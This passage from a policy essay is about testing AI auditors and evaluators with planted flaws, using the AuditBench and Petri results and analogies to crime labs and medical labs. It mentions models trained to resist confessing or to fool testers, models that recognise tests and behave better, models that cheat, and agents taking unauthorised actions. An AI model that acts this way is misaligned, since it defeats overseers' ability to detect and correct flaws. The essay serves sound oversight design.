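Houston's results show how combining results for different skills can mislead. Excluding the cases that analysts recognised and the firearms checks in which they knew they were taking part leaves about 810 blind cases. None were failures, so the overall failure rate is probably below 0.4%. But only 22 of these cases involved firearms, too few on their own to rule out a failure rate of 13% for firearms work.

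Testing people on hundreds of AI models would take a lot of labor. Taylor and colleagues' testers spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, 300 models would take 14,400 hours, about eight years of work for one person, and every auditing firm would have to do this separately. Testing AI agents takes much less labor. Sheshadri and colleagues' study involved more than 11,000 runs.

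Planting flawed records is also cheaper than training flawed models. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like its four break-ins, it could have added 300 realistic fake incidents and counted how many the search found. That would have given a rough miss rate. Without one, outsiders have to take the quality of the search on trust. An organiser could similarly add a false test record to the files for a compliance audit and see whether the auditor notices.

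### Why a good score may not last or transfer

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to have one specific behaviour can leave clear traces in a small part of it, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues think a model trained directly to fool testers may be more difficult to catch than one that became deceptive by accident. Nobody has a large collection of confirmed natural flaws to compare against, so it is uncertain whether tests with planted flaws overstate or understate an auditor's ability, and by how much.

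The score also depends heavily on how the behaviour is planted. AuditBench's best tool reached 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only light training against confessing. On models that had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An organiser could therefore make the same auditor look excellent or poor without changing the behaviours it had to find. A regulator should use several planting methods and report the results for each separately.

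Skill at finding one flaw may not carry over to another. When the AuditBench agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, its success at spotting models that defer too much to users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts. But its success at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37, apparently because it relied on the transcripts and explored less. Medical regulators deal with this problem by requiring laboratories to pass tests in each specialty they offer. Similarly, passing a test on finding hidden biases shouldn't qualify an AI auditor to assess whether a model would help someone build biological weapons.

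Tests are also unreliable if applicants can study the answers beforehand. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, which is useful for research but makes AuditBench unsuitable for licensing. A licensing body would need a steady supply of new, secret cases that also cover new kinds of failure. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours involves an agent taking unauthorised actions on real websites, which became a prominent problem in 2026.

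A firm's score can become misleading when people leave. If two of its five investigators found most of the flaws and then took jobs elsewhere, the firm would keep its pass but lose much of the skill behind it. The annual test for readers of Pap smears avoids this problem by testing each person individually. AI audits depend more on teamwork, so a regulator would probably have to test the team and retest it when its key members or main tools change.

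Even a skilled auditor may keep quiet about a flaw because reporting it could lose the auditor a client. An auditor that knows the flaw was planted doesn't face that risk, so the test can't show whether it would report a real one. A blind test could measure both skill and candour if the auditor believed it was doing a normal job. The regulator would need a developer's help to set this up, as Houston's crime lab needs help from the police, and would have to make sure the developer didn't warn the auditor.

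### Which results could justify lighter review

Problems with known answers can be used to test an outside auditor or a developer's own evaluators. A regulator can also use them to test the product itself. Each result supports a different kind of relief from external review. The time limits suggested here are judgements based on how quickly the auditor, evaluators or product is likely to change.

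| What the regulator tests | What a good result could reduce | When the relief should end |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor | How often the regulator repeats that auditor's work | After a year, or when key staff or tools change |
| A developer's internal evaluators | How many of their routine tests outsiders rerun | At the next major model, or when the team or its methods change |
| A product | Review of that version for the uses tested | When the model, safeguards or uses change |

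An auditor's test result shouldn't reduce the review of any developer, because a good auditor doesn't make its client's product safe. The result could still save the regulator a lot of work in checking auditors. A regulator with ten auditors might repeat a tenth of the examinations done by auditors with low miss rates and half of the examinations done by the rest, then adjust these shares after each test.

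Testing internal evaluators comes closest to measuring the competence that developers want credit for. If outsiders choose the planted flaws and the team finds nearly all of them, the outsiders gain little by rerunning every routine test the team has already done. But the outsiders should keep looking for kinds of failure that nobody planted. They also need to see what the company does with its evaluators' warnings, because Boeing's staff had noticed most of the weaknesses in MCAS before the crashes.

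Testing a product gives the most direct evidence about possible harm, and it can support gradually reducing checks, as Utah does for AI prescribing. But an AI model, unlike a blood sample, may recognise the test and behave better than usual. In 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. This raised a measure of how realistic its tests seemed from 4.6% to 32.8%, without significantly changing how often the models cheated. That stable rate is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and a model could still have recognised many of the tests. Regulators should therefore keep checking samples of a product's real work even after it passes.
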